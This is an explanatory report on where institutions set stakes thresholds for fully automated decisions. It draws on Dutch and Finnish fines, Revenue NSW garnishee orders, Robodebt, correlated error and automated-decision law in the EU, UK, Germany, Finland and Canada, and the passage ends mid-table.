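# Stakes thresholds for fully automated decisions: where institutions draw the line, whether it moves, and when to pull it back

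## What is a stakes threshold, and why do institutions automate small cases first?

A stakes threshold is a rule that lets a machine decide a case alone when the stakes fall below a stated line. Above the line, a person decides the case or at least examines it before the outcome takes effect. Traffic authorities, customs services and civil courts all handle very large numbers of cases that each involve little money, and they usually automate these first.

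### A camera fine, from flash to payment

Since 1990 the Netherlands has dealt with light traffic offences outside the criminal courts, under an administrative law known as the Wet Mulder. Suppose a car passes a fixed camera at 55 km/h where the limit is 50. *Besluit n.a.v. WOO-verzoek van 20 oktober 2023* (2024), a letter from CJIB, the Dutch fine-collection agency, explains who establishes the offence. *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (de Wilde and Nauta, 2025), the first full evaluation of the law, describes the rest of the process.

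1. The camera measures the speed and takes a photograph. No person is involved.
2. The photograph goes straight to CJIB, where an enforcement officer examines it and decides whether it shows an offence. Officers do this by hand for every photograph. For mobile radar, police officers do the same job.
3. Software sets the amount from a fixed tariff, and CJIB sends the fine to the registered keeper of the car, because nobody stopped the driver. No person asks who was driving, or why.
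4. The keeper pays, or misses the deadline. A missed deadline adds 50% automatically, and a second one doubles the new total, so a €100 fine becomes €150 and then €300. Nobody has to look at the case for this to happen.
5. The keeper may appeal to the public prosecutor and after that to a judge. At this point a person can consider the circumstances and reduce or annul the fine.

In 2023, keepers appealed to the prosecutor against just over 6% of fines, and prosecutors annulled about a third of the fines appealed. The first figure is a contest rate, the share of all decisions that the people affected challenge. The second is an overturn rate, the share of challenged decisions that are reversed. Together, these rates mean that roughly 2% of all fines were annulled on appeal. Not every annulment means the fine was a mistake, since prosecutors also annul fines out of leniency and sometimes impose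 an adjusted fine afterwards.

About three quarters of Dutch traffic fines start with automatic detection, but they are not strictly imposed by a machine, because an officer looks at the photograph. English practice is similar. At Kent Police, staff view each camera offence and check the recorded speed by a second method. The Dutch officer, however, only confirms that the offence took place and cannot change the amount.

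### Who looks, and when

Full automation means a decision takes effect on a person without any human having examined that case. Finnish Customs uses nearly the same definition and counts about 13.4 million of the 13.7 million decisions it issued in 2024, or 98%, as automatic. Human review means a person examines the case and can change the outcome before it takes effect. Review on request means a person examines the case only if someone affected objects after the decision. The Dutch camera fine combines human review of the photograph with review on request of everything else.

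Dutch fines for uninsured vehicles show how similar these arrangements can be. The Dutch vehicle authority compares its registers every day to find uninsured vehicles, and an officer then decides whether to fine the keeper. In 2015 the appeal court at Arnhem-Leeuwarden treated this as a fully automated process, because it understood that a fine followed in every case and that nobody had adequately ruled out special circumstances. The Dutch Supreme Court disagreed in 2016. De Wilde and Nauta explain that the court read the power to fine as not depending on someone first checking for special circumstances.

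Finland can penalise the owner of an uninsured vehicle without involving an official. According to *Automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotto liikennevakuutuksen laiminlyöntiasioissa* (2024), the State Treasury's formal decision on the procedure, the agency issues about 40,000 charges a year for uninsured vehicles, some 70% of them at the minimum amount. It first sends the owner a letter inviting an explanation. If the owner replies in writing, an official takes over the case. If not, software issues the charge using rules fixed in advance, without machine learning. The charge comes with a notice that the decision was automatic and instructions for requesting a revision.

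Human review can also exist only on paper. Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, described how this might happen to a judge given 1,000 machine decisions to approve. Legal Cheek quotes his prediction that "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval". Review is nominal when it rarely changes an outcome because reviewers lack the time, information or incentive. The number of people in a process is therefore weak evidence of how much protection it gives, compared with how often they change an outcome.

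The line for automation is seldom a single number. *Decisions on the use of automation*, from the Legal Register Centre, the Finnish agency that collects fines, lists the conditions under which software may decide a request for more time to pay. The extension must be for a year at most, which limits the stakes. The applicant must also be a natural person with a delivery address in Finland and must give illness, unemployment or poor finances as the reason, conditions that serve more to keep the case simple. The State Treasury's line for uninsured vehicles contains no sum of money. It depends on whether the case calls for individual judgement, and the Treasury mentions the small size of most charges only as part of its justification. Low stakes and easy cases often occur together, but they are separate reasons for automating, and an institution that relies on one may not have the other.

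### Clearing, penalising and deciding between parties

The type of decision a machine makes alone matters as much as the sum involved. The mildest is to clear a case by accepting a declaration, granting a request, or dropping a suspicion. If the Legal Register Centre's software wrongly grants someone extra months to pay, the state is paid late but no individual is harmed. These errors are hard to detect because people do not appeal decisions in their favour. The only way to find them is to spot-check cases, as a manager at Kent Police does with cancelled offences.

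When a machine penalises someone by mistake, the harm falls on that one person, who then has a reason to complain. Contest and overturn rates are therefore informative about the machine's errors, provided that the person knows about the penalty and can act on it.

When a decision is between two parties, no error is harmless, because one party loses what the other gains. Most automation in this area avoids the problem by acting only when nobody objects. *Small Claims* (Ginzburg, 2024), a comparative report for the Council of Europe, describes the usual procedure, the order for payment. The claimant submits the details of a debt as structured data, naming the evidence without attaching it. In some countries a court officer checks the claim. The court's system then generates an order and posts it to the defendant. If the defendant objects in time, the order lapses and the dispute goes to ordinary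 litigation. Otherwise the order becomes enforceable, although no person or machine has weighed the merits. In Austria about 72% of all civil cases end this way without a judge.

Software that decides a contested case would go much further. *AI Jurisprudence* (Datzov, 2024) distinguishes AI-assisted, AI-led and AI-automated judges, and only the last meets the definition of full automation used here.

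### The argument for starting small

The most obvious reason to automate small cases first is cost. An official's time can cost more than the sum in dispute, so carefully reviewing every case would cost more than it saved. The State Treasury says that handling its routine charges individually is neither appropriate nor possible. The savings can be large. Ginzburg reports that in Portugal, 30 part-time clerks took over payment-order work that had occupied 60 full-time and 460 part-time clerks. Institutions say they spend the time saved on harder cases, and the Treasury gives this as its purpose.

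High caseloads also push institutions to automate small cases. Before 1990, Dutch police and prosecutors treated minor traffic offences as crimes and offered offenders a settlement. DSP-groep, the research firm that led the evaluation, recounts in a 2026 note to the Dutch parliament that many offenders never paid, and the resulting summonses and court sessions badly overloaded the system. Without a quick standard decision, a case would realistically have received a very slow one or none at all. Vos made a similar point about civil courts in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*. He suggested that people with injury claims might prefer to have an AI set their damages at once rather than wait two years for a judge to reach much the same figure.

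Errors in small cases also seem to do little harm and to be reversible. A refund can undo a wrongful €60 fine, but no remedy can give back time wrongly spent in prison. An institution that starts with small cases can therefore learn about its system's faults while they do little damage, if it collects the evidence.

Whether people want this is less certain. Vos thinks they will. According to Legal Futures' *Vos*, the judge told one audience that parties to small claims often want a quick, free resolution and do not much mind whether it is dependable. Lord Briggs, another senior English judge, has suggested that there may be a threshold below which litigants would accept a decision by AI, as Wiggin's *AI and justice from a tsunami of claims to robot judges* reports. Both are predictions, but Portugal has figures on behaviour. Between 2019 and 2023, claimants there filed 636,330 requests for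 automatic payment orders and only 6,548 under a simplified court procedure that covers contract debts. The automatic route took three months on average, compared with twelve for the court procedure. But claimants chose the route, so the figures do not show what defendants would have preferred. Across Europe, many such claimants are phone companies, utilities and debt collectors.

### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and the balance of interests

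The classic legal statement of this trade-off is *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a US Supreme Court decision from February 1976 that did not involve computers. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that his disability had ended, and the payments stopped. Eldridge sued, arguing that the Constitution's guarantee of due process required a hearing before the benefits ended, not only afterwards. Two lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed them six to two.

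The opinion, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces, names three factors for deciding how much procedure a person is due:

- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk of an erroneous deprivation under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any additional safeguard
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguard would take

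On the first factor, the Court noted that Eldridge would receive full back payment if he won, so only his income in the meantime was at stake. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before people on welfare lost their benefits, because they might have nothing to live on while they waited. Disability benefits did not depend on need, so the Court thought the hardship would probably be smaller, though it conceded that the wait exceeded a year and that the hardship might be significant. On the second factor, it considered written medical reports reliable enough that a hearing would add little. On the third, it expected nearly everyone to ask for a hearing if benefits continued until it took place, but it added that cost alone could not settle the matter.

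The parties also argued over how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters noted that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The Court replied in a footnote (included in LSU's online copy) that this figure overstated the problem. As a share of all benefit denials, the reversal rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% after excluding the reversals that came quickly, at the reconsideration stage. Because these rates differ so much, the overturn rate among appealed decisions needs to be kept separate from the share of all decisions reversed.

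*Mathews* supports stakes thresholds up to a point. The Court accepted that smaller interests warrant less procedure, and that the test is the risk of error "as applied to the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". On this reasoning, an extra check is worth having when the harm it prevents outweighs its cost. But the decision in *Mathews* was far from fully automated. A physician and a trained evaluator had examined the file, a federal examiner had reviewed their conclusion, and Eldridge had received the reasons and answered them in writing. The Court allowed the government to postpone an oral hearing only after people had decided the case. The Court also measured the private interest by what the loss would do to the recipient, which a threshold in euros or dollars does not capture.

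### The argument against

A sum that is small for most people can be too much for some. DSP-groep describes two groups whom Dutch traffic fines repeatedly push into debt. People in the first group live with poverty, low literacy, mental illness, addiction or an unstable home. They open letters late or not at all and miss the deadlines, and the surcharges then triple the fine. People in the second group have overdrawn accounts, so the direct debit for their car insurance fails, the daily register check finds the car uninsured, and they get a fine they cannot pay either. The evaluation did not systematically measure how much debt the fines cause, so the size of these groups is unknown. How the fines lead to debt is clear enough, and the Dutch government planned a trial of a free first reminder from July 2026.

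This weakens the usual safeguard, review on request. Both the Finnish charge and the order for payment become automatic when the person fails to answer. Their designers treat silence as a sign that there is nothing to dispute. That will often be right, but someone who has not understood the letter would also be expected to stay silent. Ginzburg warns of defendants who have formally received notice but do not know that a case exists, and recommends sending the first claim on paper unless the law already obliges the defendant to receive documents electronically.

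Low contest rates are ambiguous for the same reason. In Austria, defendants contest about 8% of claims worth up to €15,000 and about 42% of claims between €15,000 and €75,000. Small claims may be correct more often, or a defendant who owes nothing may pay €200 because contesting the claim isn't worth the time and worry. These explanations have opposite implications for automation, and contest rates alone are not enough to tell which is right.

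Faults in small decisions add up across many cases. If keepers had appealed against the nearly eight million Dutch fines of 2024 at the 2023 rate, and succeeded as often, prosecutors would have annulled around 160,000 of them, even though an officer or other official decides on every fine. Faults can also accumulate for one person. De Wilde and Nauta describe owners who had scrapped a car, or left a moped in pieces in a shed, without telling the vehicle authority, and were fined every three months for lack of insurance. Each fine was modest and followed correctly from the register, so reviewing one alone would not have revealed the harm from repeated fines. With surcharges, the debts became enormous, and some people went to jail for not paying. The authority now fines at most twice a year and sends warnings in many cases.

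Reversibility also has limits, because an error can be reversed only while someone has both the right and the ability to reverse it. In *What a difference a year makes*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Vos says one reason for caution about machine judgments is that courts are the last resort, so a wrong decision usually stands once any appeal is over.

### What the evidence can test

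Both arguments depend on factual claims about, for example, how often small decisions are wrong, who challenges them, and what happens to people who do not. Three bodies of experience provide evidence about these claims.

In traffic enforcement, the state issues millions of fixed penalties, each against one person and based on a measurement. It is the best place to find out how common errors are when the question is simple, and whether the people affected catch them. It offers little guidance on cases that depend on whom to believe.

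Small-claims systems that use online dispute resolution (ODR) add the second party missing so far. ODR means handling a dispute from filing to outcome on an internet platform, with or without automated decisions. These systems can show whether defendants take part when a case moves online, whether the gains go to both sides or mainly to companies that file in bulk, and how far software has moved from carrying messages to deciding outcomes.

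China's leadership has pursued court automation as national policy, while elsewhere individual agencies or courts have mostly automated one procedure at a time. China's "smart courts", as they are officially called, run on shared digital systems, including AI that analyses cases and drafts judgments. They can show what happens to judges' discretion when judges across the country are given the same tools and ordered to use them, though it is hard to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the orders.

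## What makes a case low-stakes, and when does a small sum mislead?

The sum of money in a case is the easiest measure of its stakes, but an institution could use several others, and they often rank cases differently. A $200 fine that causes a driver to lose their licence may have much more serious consequences than a $1,000 tax bill.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
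| Money in dispute | The direct loss if the decision is wrong | What the loss does to the person, and any harm other than money |
| Money relative to income | How heavy the loss is for that person | Savings, debts and dependants |
| Type of penalty | The difference between losing money and losing a licence or liberty | What happens later if the person does not comply |
| Knock-on effects | Harm that follows through a licence, credit record or job | Effects that never reach the institution's own records |
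| Reversibility | Whether a correction can restore the person's position | Harm during the wait, and errors nobody reports |
| Vulnerability | Who is least able to absorb a loss or object to it | People whose circumstances the institution does not know |
| Total across all cases | The damage a single fault can do | How that damage falls on individuals |

Income is the most immediate reason a small sum can be high-stakes. When a court in New South Wales orders an employer to deduct a debt from someone's pay, the worker must keep at least 626.10 Australian dollars a week, according to the Local Court of New South Wales' *Garnishee Amounts*. A $300 fine is nearly half of that minimum, but only a tenth of a weekly wage of $3,000. A threshold relative to income would account for this difference, but it would require accurate, current income data, which an agency that issues fines rarely has.

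The type of penalty can change as a case proceeds. Drivers caught by seatbelt cameras can lose their licences through penalty points, but they can also lose them over an unpaid fine that carries no points. Revenue NSW's *What happens if you don't pay your fine?* lists licence suspension, seizure of goods and deductions from wages or bank accounts among the next steps, each of which can add as much as $65 to the debt. A threshold based only on the original fine would leave out all of these consequences.

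### Revenue NSW: from a fine to an empty bank account

Revenue NSW collects taxes, fines and other debts for the state of New South Wales. Since 1998 it has been able to issue garnishee orders for unpaid fines. These orders tell a third party that owes the debtor money, such as an employer or a bank, to pay the agency instead. Staff originally issued the orders by hand. In January 2016 software began issuing them to Australia's four largest banks without anyone approving them.

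The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), a case study by the official who investigates complaints about state agencies, describes the original process. A $100 fine could grow like this:

1. The person did not pay after a first notice and a reminder. Software issued an enforcement order and added $65.
2. The person still did not pay. Software asked the roads authority to suspend the person's licence or vehicle registration, which added $40.
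3. Two weeks later, another program chose the next step. Its rules favoured bank orders because they were cheap and tended to work, and an overdue balance of $20 was enough to qualify.
4. That night the order went to a bank in a file with thousands of others, and a further $65 brought the debt to $270.
5. The bank paid over $270, or everything in the account if it held less. If this did not clear the debt, the software could try again after 14 days, or try another bank.

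The early notices warned of further action, but Revenue NSW sent nothing when it issued the order or afterwards. People typically found out when they noticed the money was gone.

The agency issued 6,905 garnishee orders in the year to June 2011 and more than 1.6 million in the year to June 2019. The later orders concerned only about 237,500 people, because the software often tried several banks before it found an account. The average recovery was about $500 per order, presumably counting only orders that recovered money, so these cases were small if judged by the sum alone.

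People told the NSW Ombudsman that they had found at the checkout that they could not pay for groceries, or that they could not buy a ticket home. Many did not dispute the fine. *Revenue NSW* (2024), the Ombudsman's report of a later investigation, makes clear that their complaint was about the immediate effect of losing the money. The overturn rate for the fines would therefore have been a poor measure of this harm, since the fines could all have been correct.

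The report also compares bank orders with property seizure. Seizure usually takes durable goods that a person can live without, and somebody has to handle each case. A bank order can take money needed for food and transport, and software can carry it out remotely. Two enforcement actions for the same $500 can therefore have quite different stakes.

A refund did not always resolve the problem either. For a time, Revenue NSW gave anyone who reported hardship an initial $100 for basics such as food. Some complainants said staff had suggested borrowing from relatives. The law treats a hardship refund as a postponement, so the person still owes the refunded amount.

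### What Revenue NSW changed

In August 2016 the agency began telling banks to leave a minimum balance of $447.70 in each account. Parliament put the same figure into law through the *Justice Legislation Amendment Act (No 2) 2017*, and the minimum has since risen with prices, reaching $587.50 in April 2024. The agency also limited the $65 garnishee fee to one per person and dropped it for debts under $400.

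Refund requests fell from 1,963 in the year to June 2016 to 870 the following year, and complaints to the Ombudsman fell from 214 to 118. The minimum balance is the most likely cause, though the agency also changed how it handled hardship around the same time. A drop in the number of orders probably does not explain the falls, since the annual total was still rising towards its peak.

The minimum protects only one balance at one moment, whether that money has to last three days or a month. Some people have complained that their bank ignored it. Federal law separately protects recent welfare payments, up to the amount received in the past four weeks minus withdrawals. That protected amount can exceed the state minimum, and Revenue NSW left banks to calculate it.

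In September 2018 Revenue NSW added a machine-learning model to keep vulnerable people out of the process. Developers trained it on about 60,000 people whom staff had already judged eligible for a refund, using variables such as age, past payment plans, time in prison and whether the person's address was public housing. If the model estimates at least a 35% chance that someone is vulnerable, the system issues no order. The agency reported 96% accuracy, but it measured this against its own earlier decisions, so the model may well miss vulnerable people who are unlike those who had asked for help.

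In November 2018 the model excluded about 2,800 people, who together owed up to $27 million, or an average of up to $9,600 each. Few individual fines are that large, so many of these people had probably accumulated several.

The last major change put a person back into the process. The Fines Act lets the head of Revenue NSW, or an authorised employee, issue an order only if "satisfied" that the law permits enforcement. Senior counsel advised the Ombudsman in 2020 that the original system had been unlawful, because no authorised person had been satisfied of this before orders were issued. By then, an employee was approving each day's list. On 23 March 2020 the list contained 7,386 people, and the employee received a summary with green and red lights showing whether the cases met the rules. The software had already applied the same rules, so the lights were almost always green. Counsel doubted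 that this approval was enough to meet the Act's requirement.

In 2024 the Ombudsman formally found that the use of the system for fines had been contrary to law until March 2019. It made a milder finding for the following three years, that the system was defective but there was no direct evidence that staff had approved the lists without thinking. The agency added explanations of the lights and a box for the employee to tick, and the state's Solicitor General considered the version in use since May 2022 lawful. The NSW Government announced that the head of Revenue NSW had agreed to carry out all the Ombudsman's recommendations.

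These legal repairs had little to do with the hardship. Complaints had more than halved before any employee began approving the lists, and an employee looking at thousands of green lights could not have known who needed the money for food. The minimum balance gave some protection to every account holder, including those who never complained.

### Robodebt: a wrong rule applied to everyone

The Australian government ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with the annual income in their tax records. Staff had previously investigated mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records, but Robodebt left recipients to explain them. If recipients did not produce evidence, the scheme treated their annual income as if they had earned it in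 equal fortnightly amounts.

Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so averaging could give the wrong result for anyone with uneven earnings. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the $26,000 across 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. The person seems to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, and receives a bill for benefits they were entitled to.

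The Australian government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That averages at most about $4,300 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000, which would bring the average below $3,500 if the total is the same. A civil court would usually treat a dispute of that size as a small claim, but it is a large debt for someone living on benefits.

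A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and had not complied with the law on calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). In the preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". Another passage, quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes people as "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, a harm that no measure based on money would have captured.

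The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts.

People mostly did owe the fines that Revenue NSW collected through garnishee orders, and the harm came from how it took the money. In Robodebt, the calculation itself was wrong, whether a computer or a clerk did it, so sending every case above some sum to staff would not have helped if they had to use the same method.

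### Correlated error and total stakes

Suppose software decides 100,000 cases worth $300 each, or $30 million in total. If each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the software will make about 1,000 errors, and the people affected will together lose about $300,000. In 95% of such batches, the total loss would fall between roughly $281,000 and $319,000.

Now suppose the software makes no random errors, but one of its rules is wrong and applies to every case. All 100,000 decisions are wrong, and the total loss is $30 million, a hundred times as much, although nobody loses more than $300 in either scenario.

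An expected loss can conceal this difference. If there is a 1% chance that the rule is wrong, the expected loss is 1% of $30 million, which is again $300,000. But 99 times out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and the remaining time everything does. The spread of the total loss around its average, measured as a standard deviation, is

s × √( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

Here n is the number of cases, s the sum at stake in each, p the chance of error, and ρ the correlation between errors in any two cases. If errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the spread is about $9,400. If a fault affects either every case or none, ρ is 1 and the spread is about $3 million. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives a spread of about $300,000, which is as large as the expected loss.

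A cap on each case limits the loss per case but not the number of cases, which automation makes easy to increase. The worst possible total loss is the cap multiplied by the number of cases. If Revenue NSW had never taken more than $300 from anyone, its 6,905 orders in 2010–11 could have cost people at most about $2.1 million. Under the same cap, the 237,500 people affected in 2018–19 could have lost up to about $71 million.

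Clerks make random errors, and a misleading manual can lead everyone who follows it to make the same mistake. Software applies a faulty rule more uniformly than clerks do, and usually much faster. The NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021) identifies the translation of legislation into code as a key risk because one mistake can produce unlawful decisions "at scale".

Once somebody finds the fault behind a shared error, one correction can reach everyone, whereas scattered errors have to be found one by one. Australia cancelled the averaged debts as a class, including those of people who had never objected. But it is hard to turn an individual complaint into a change to the rule. Tribunals rejected income averaging in many cases while the scheme went on applying it to other people. The total loss grew with every new case, so the time it takes to stop a faulty rule matters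 as much as the size of each debt.

### A money cap with exclusions

Despite these problems, a money cap is a single number that an institution can publish and anyone can check against their own letter. Officials cannot easily bend it to suit a case. A vulnerability score requires personal data, and the person being scored cannot calculate it themselves. An income test can fail as Robodebt did, by getting the income wrong.

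An agency could still get around a cap by dividing a large debt into several small ones, or by counting the original fine and leaving out the fees. Applying the cap to everything a person owes the agency, fees included, would solve both problems. It would also exclude some vulnerable people from full automation without predicting anything about them. Many of the 2,800 people whom Revenue NSW's model excluded would probably have exceeded a cap of, say, $2,000 on total debt.

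A protected balance prevents accounts from being emptied, which no ordinary cap can do. A $300 limit per order would still have allowed the software to take the last $300 from an account. The protected balance is also a single public number, so it adds little complexity, although it depends on the banks to apply it.

Exclusions based on recorded facts are the next simplest. Revenue NSW's rules left out people under 18 or over 70, people in custody, and anyone who had contacted the agency or made a part payment in the past 14 days. A person can check and correct these facts. But the exclusions miss someone who is ill, does not contact the agency and has no record with it, which is the best argument for adding a predictive model. If the model only moves people from automatic enforcement to human attention, wrongly excluding someone takes some staff time and delays payment, while wrongly including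 someone leaves them where they would have been without the model.

Exclusions also have to work in practice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that the benefits agency document them clearly and build them into the technical specifications. It also recommends that markers of vulnerability not expire automatically and that, before a programme begins, the agency consult advocacy groups about who might struggle with it.

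None of these exclusions would have prevented Robodebt, because they limit who is subject to a rule but don't test whether the rule is right. If exclusions removed 10,000 of the 100,000 people in the earlier example, a faulty rule could still cost the others $27 million. Limiting that loss requires a second cap, on the number of cases the software may decide before an independent reviewer checks the rule against the law and evidence from real cases. At $300 a case, a first batch of 1,000 would limit the loss to $300,000 even if every decision were wrong.

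## What kinds of line do laws draw around automated decisions?

Lawmakers have drawn the line around automated decisions according to how a decision affects someone, whether it calls for judgement, its impact score, a list of offences, or the sector in which the software is used. Few general laws on automated decisions set a monetary threshold. Small-claims courts have money limits, but these determine which procedure a dispute follows, not whether a person decides it.

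To compare these kinds of line, suppose an authority matches two registers, finds that a car had no insurance for several weeks, and wants to send the registered owner a €400 penalty. The owner says they had already sold the car. Can software impose the penalty alone, and does the owner's objection matter?

### Effect on the person: the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract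 or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The GDPR's rule hardly works as a stakes threshold for state penalties. A penalty changes what someone legally owes, so on a plain reading it has a legal effect whether it is €4 or €4,000. The size of the effect matters only for decisions without legal consequences, and the law doesn't set a figure for those either. Its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

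A public authority can seldom rely on contract or consent to penalise someone, so it needs a law that authorises the automated decision. National parliaments therefore draw much of the line, and they can be permissive. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR lifts the prohibition for any automated decision needed to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public-interest task, provided that the decision does not rely on profiling. Penalties for criminal offences fall under a separate EU directive on law enforcement, which has a similar prohibition and exception.

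The word "solely" might also let an organisation escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the agency would have had no duties if it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

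The duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender, as Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. But the ruling did not make every score a decision. The court sent the case back to Germany for a judge to establish, among other things, whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, that depends mainly on how lenders behave. The same score could thus count as an automated decision at a bank that always follows it, but not at one that often departs from it.

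### The Digital Omnibus and the text of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two changes. The article would state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

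Member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, were less supportive of the new wording. Their May 2026 draft restored the "right not to be subject", according to Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*. The draft also moved the point about contracts into a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide interpretation but is not binding like an article. A leaked June draft from the Council of the EU (2026) includes a recital under which organisations should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

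None of this is law yet, and Article 22 still applies as the EU adopted it in 2016. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February. A draft report from two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee text proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

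The dispute matters more to banks and insurers than to the car's owner. The June draft keeps the exception for decisions that a law authorises, so a state would still need to pass such a law to automate a €400 penalty.

### The UK's looser version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that these came into effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. The line still depends on whether a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, but an organisation no longer has to fit a decision that crosses it into one of three exceptions. The organisation still needs a lawful basis for using the data, and it must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest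 the outcome.

Stricter rules remain for special category data, which is sensitive information such as health, ethnicity or religion (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Issuing an ordinary insurance penalty would not require such data, but considering a request to cancel one because the owner was in hospital might.

Under the EU rule, a law must authorise a public authority's automated decision. Under the UK rule, the authority needs a legal power to impose the penalty, but data protection law no longer requires a statute that allows software to do it. Other law can still prevent automation. A British agency whose statute required an official to be "satisfied" before acting could face the same objection as Revenue NSW, even if it complied with data protection law.

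The Act also defines a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An employee approving thousands of cases from a summary of green lights would probably not count as meaningful involvement. The Act lets ministers make regulations on what counts, so they could move this part of the line without a new act of Parliament. The UK's data protection regulator began consulting on updated guidance on 31 March 2026.

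### Absence of discretion: Germany and Finland

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion about what to do nor latitude in assessing whether the legal conditions are met. These requirements apply regardless of the size of the decision's effect.

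Whether an authority has discretion depends on the wording of the law, not the amount of money involved. If a statute says the authority *must* charge €400 when a car is uninsured, it has no discretion. If the statute says it *may* charge up to €400, an official has to choose, and section 35a rules out full automation even for a €10 charge. Software could in principle issue a bill for €400,000 if a rule fixed the amount and another provision permitted automation.

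Section 35a leaves permission for particular uses to other laws, such as the federal law on vehicle registration. The Act also requires an authority that uses automatic systems to consider relevant facts that the person raises and the system would not have found. Our car owner's sale contract is such a fact, so a form with no space to mention the sale would be a legal problem as well as an inconvenience.

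The rule covers less of German administration than its wording suggests. Tax and social security have their own provisions, which allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and do not expressly exclude discretion. Tax law also adds duties to select cases for checking. Regulatory fines, including most traffic fines, fall outside the Administrative Procedure Act, and the law on those fines gives the authority discretion over whether to pursue an offence. A €400 penalty could therefore fall under quite different rules depending on whether it is a fine or an administrative charge.

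In 2023, Finland added a chapter of general rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may decide a case automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The software must follow rules that people have written in advance, which excludes models that learn their rules from data. Anyone who receives an unfavourable automated decision must be able to ask for a revision free of charge.

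The Finnish test is more flexible than the German one because officials can split a case. For example, a person could decide whether an illness excuses a late payment and leave software to calculate and issue the result. But the authority itself assesses in advance which circumstances need individual consideration. A separate law on public information management requires it to record this reasoning in a formal decision before it starts using the system. The State Treasury's decision on uninsured vehicles, for example, lets outsiders read and challenge the agency's reasons for thinking its routine charges need no judgement.

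### Graded impact: Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to a calculated stakes threshold. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, introduced it in 2019 for federal departments. It is an administrative policy rather than a statute, and it does not bind the provinces, which handle most traffic fines.

Before using a system, a department fills in an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The system gets risk points based on factors such as whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable, how long the effects will last, how easily the department can reverse them, and what data the system uses. It gets mitigation points for measures such as consultation, bias testing and a process for recording overrides. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, determine the system's level.

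| Level | Score | Typical effect of a decision | Who makes the final decision |
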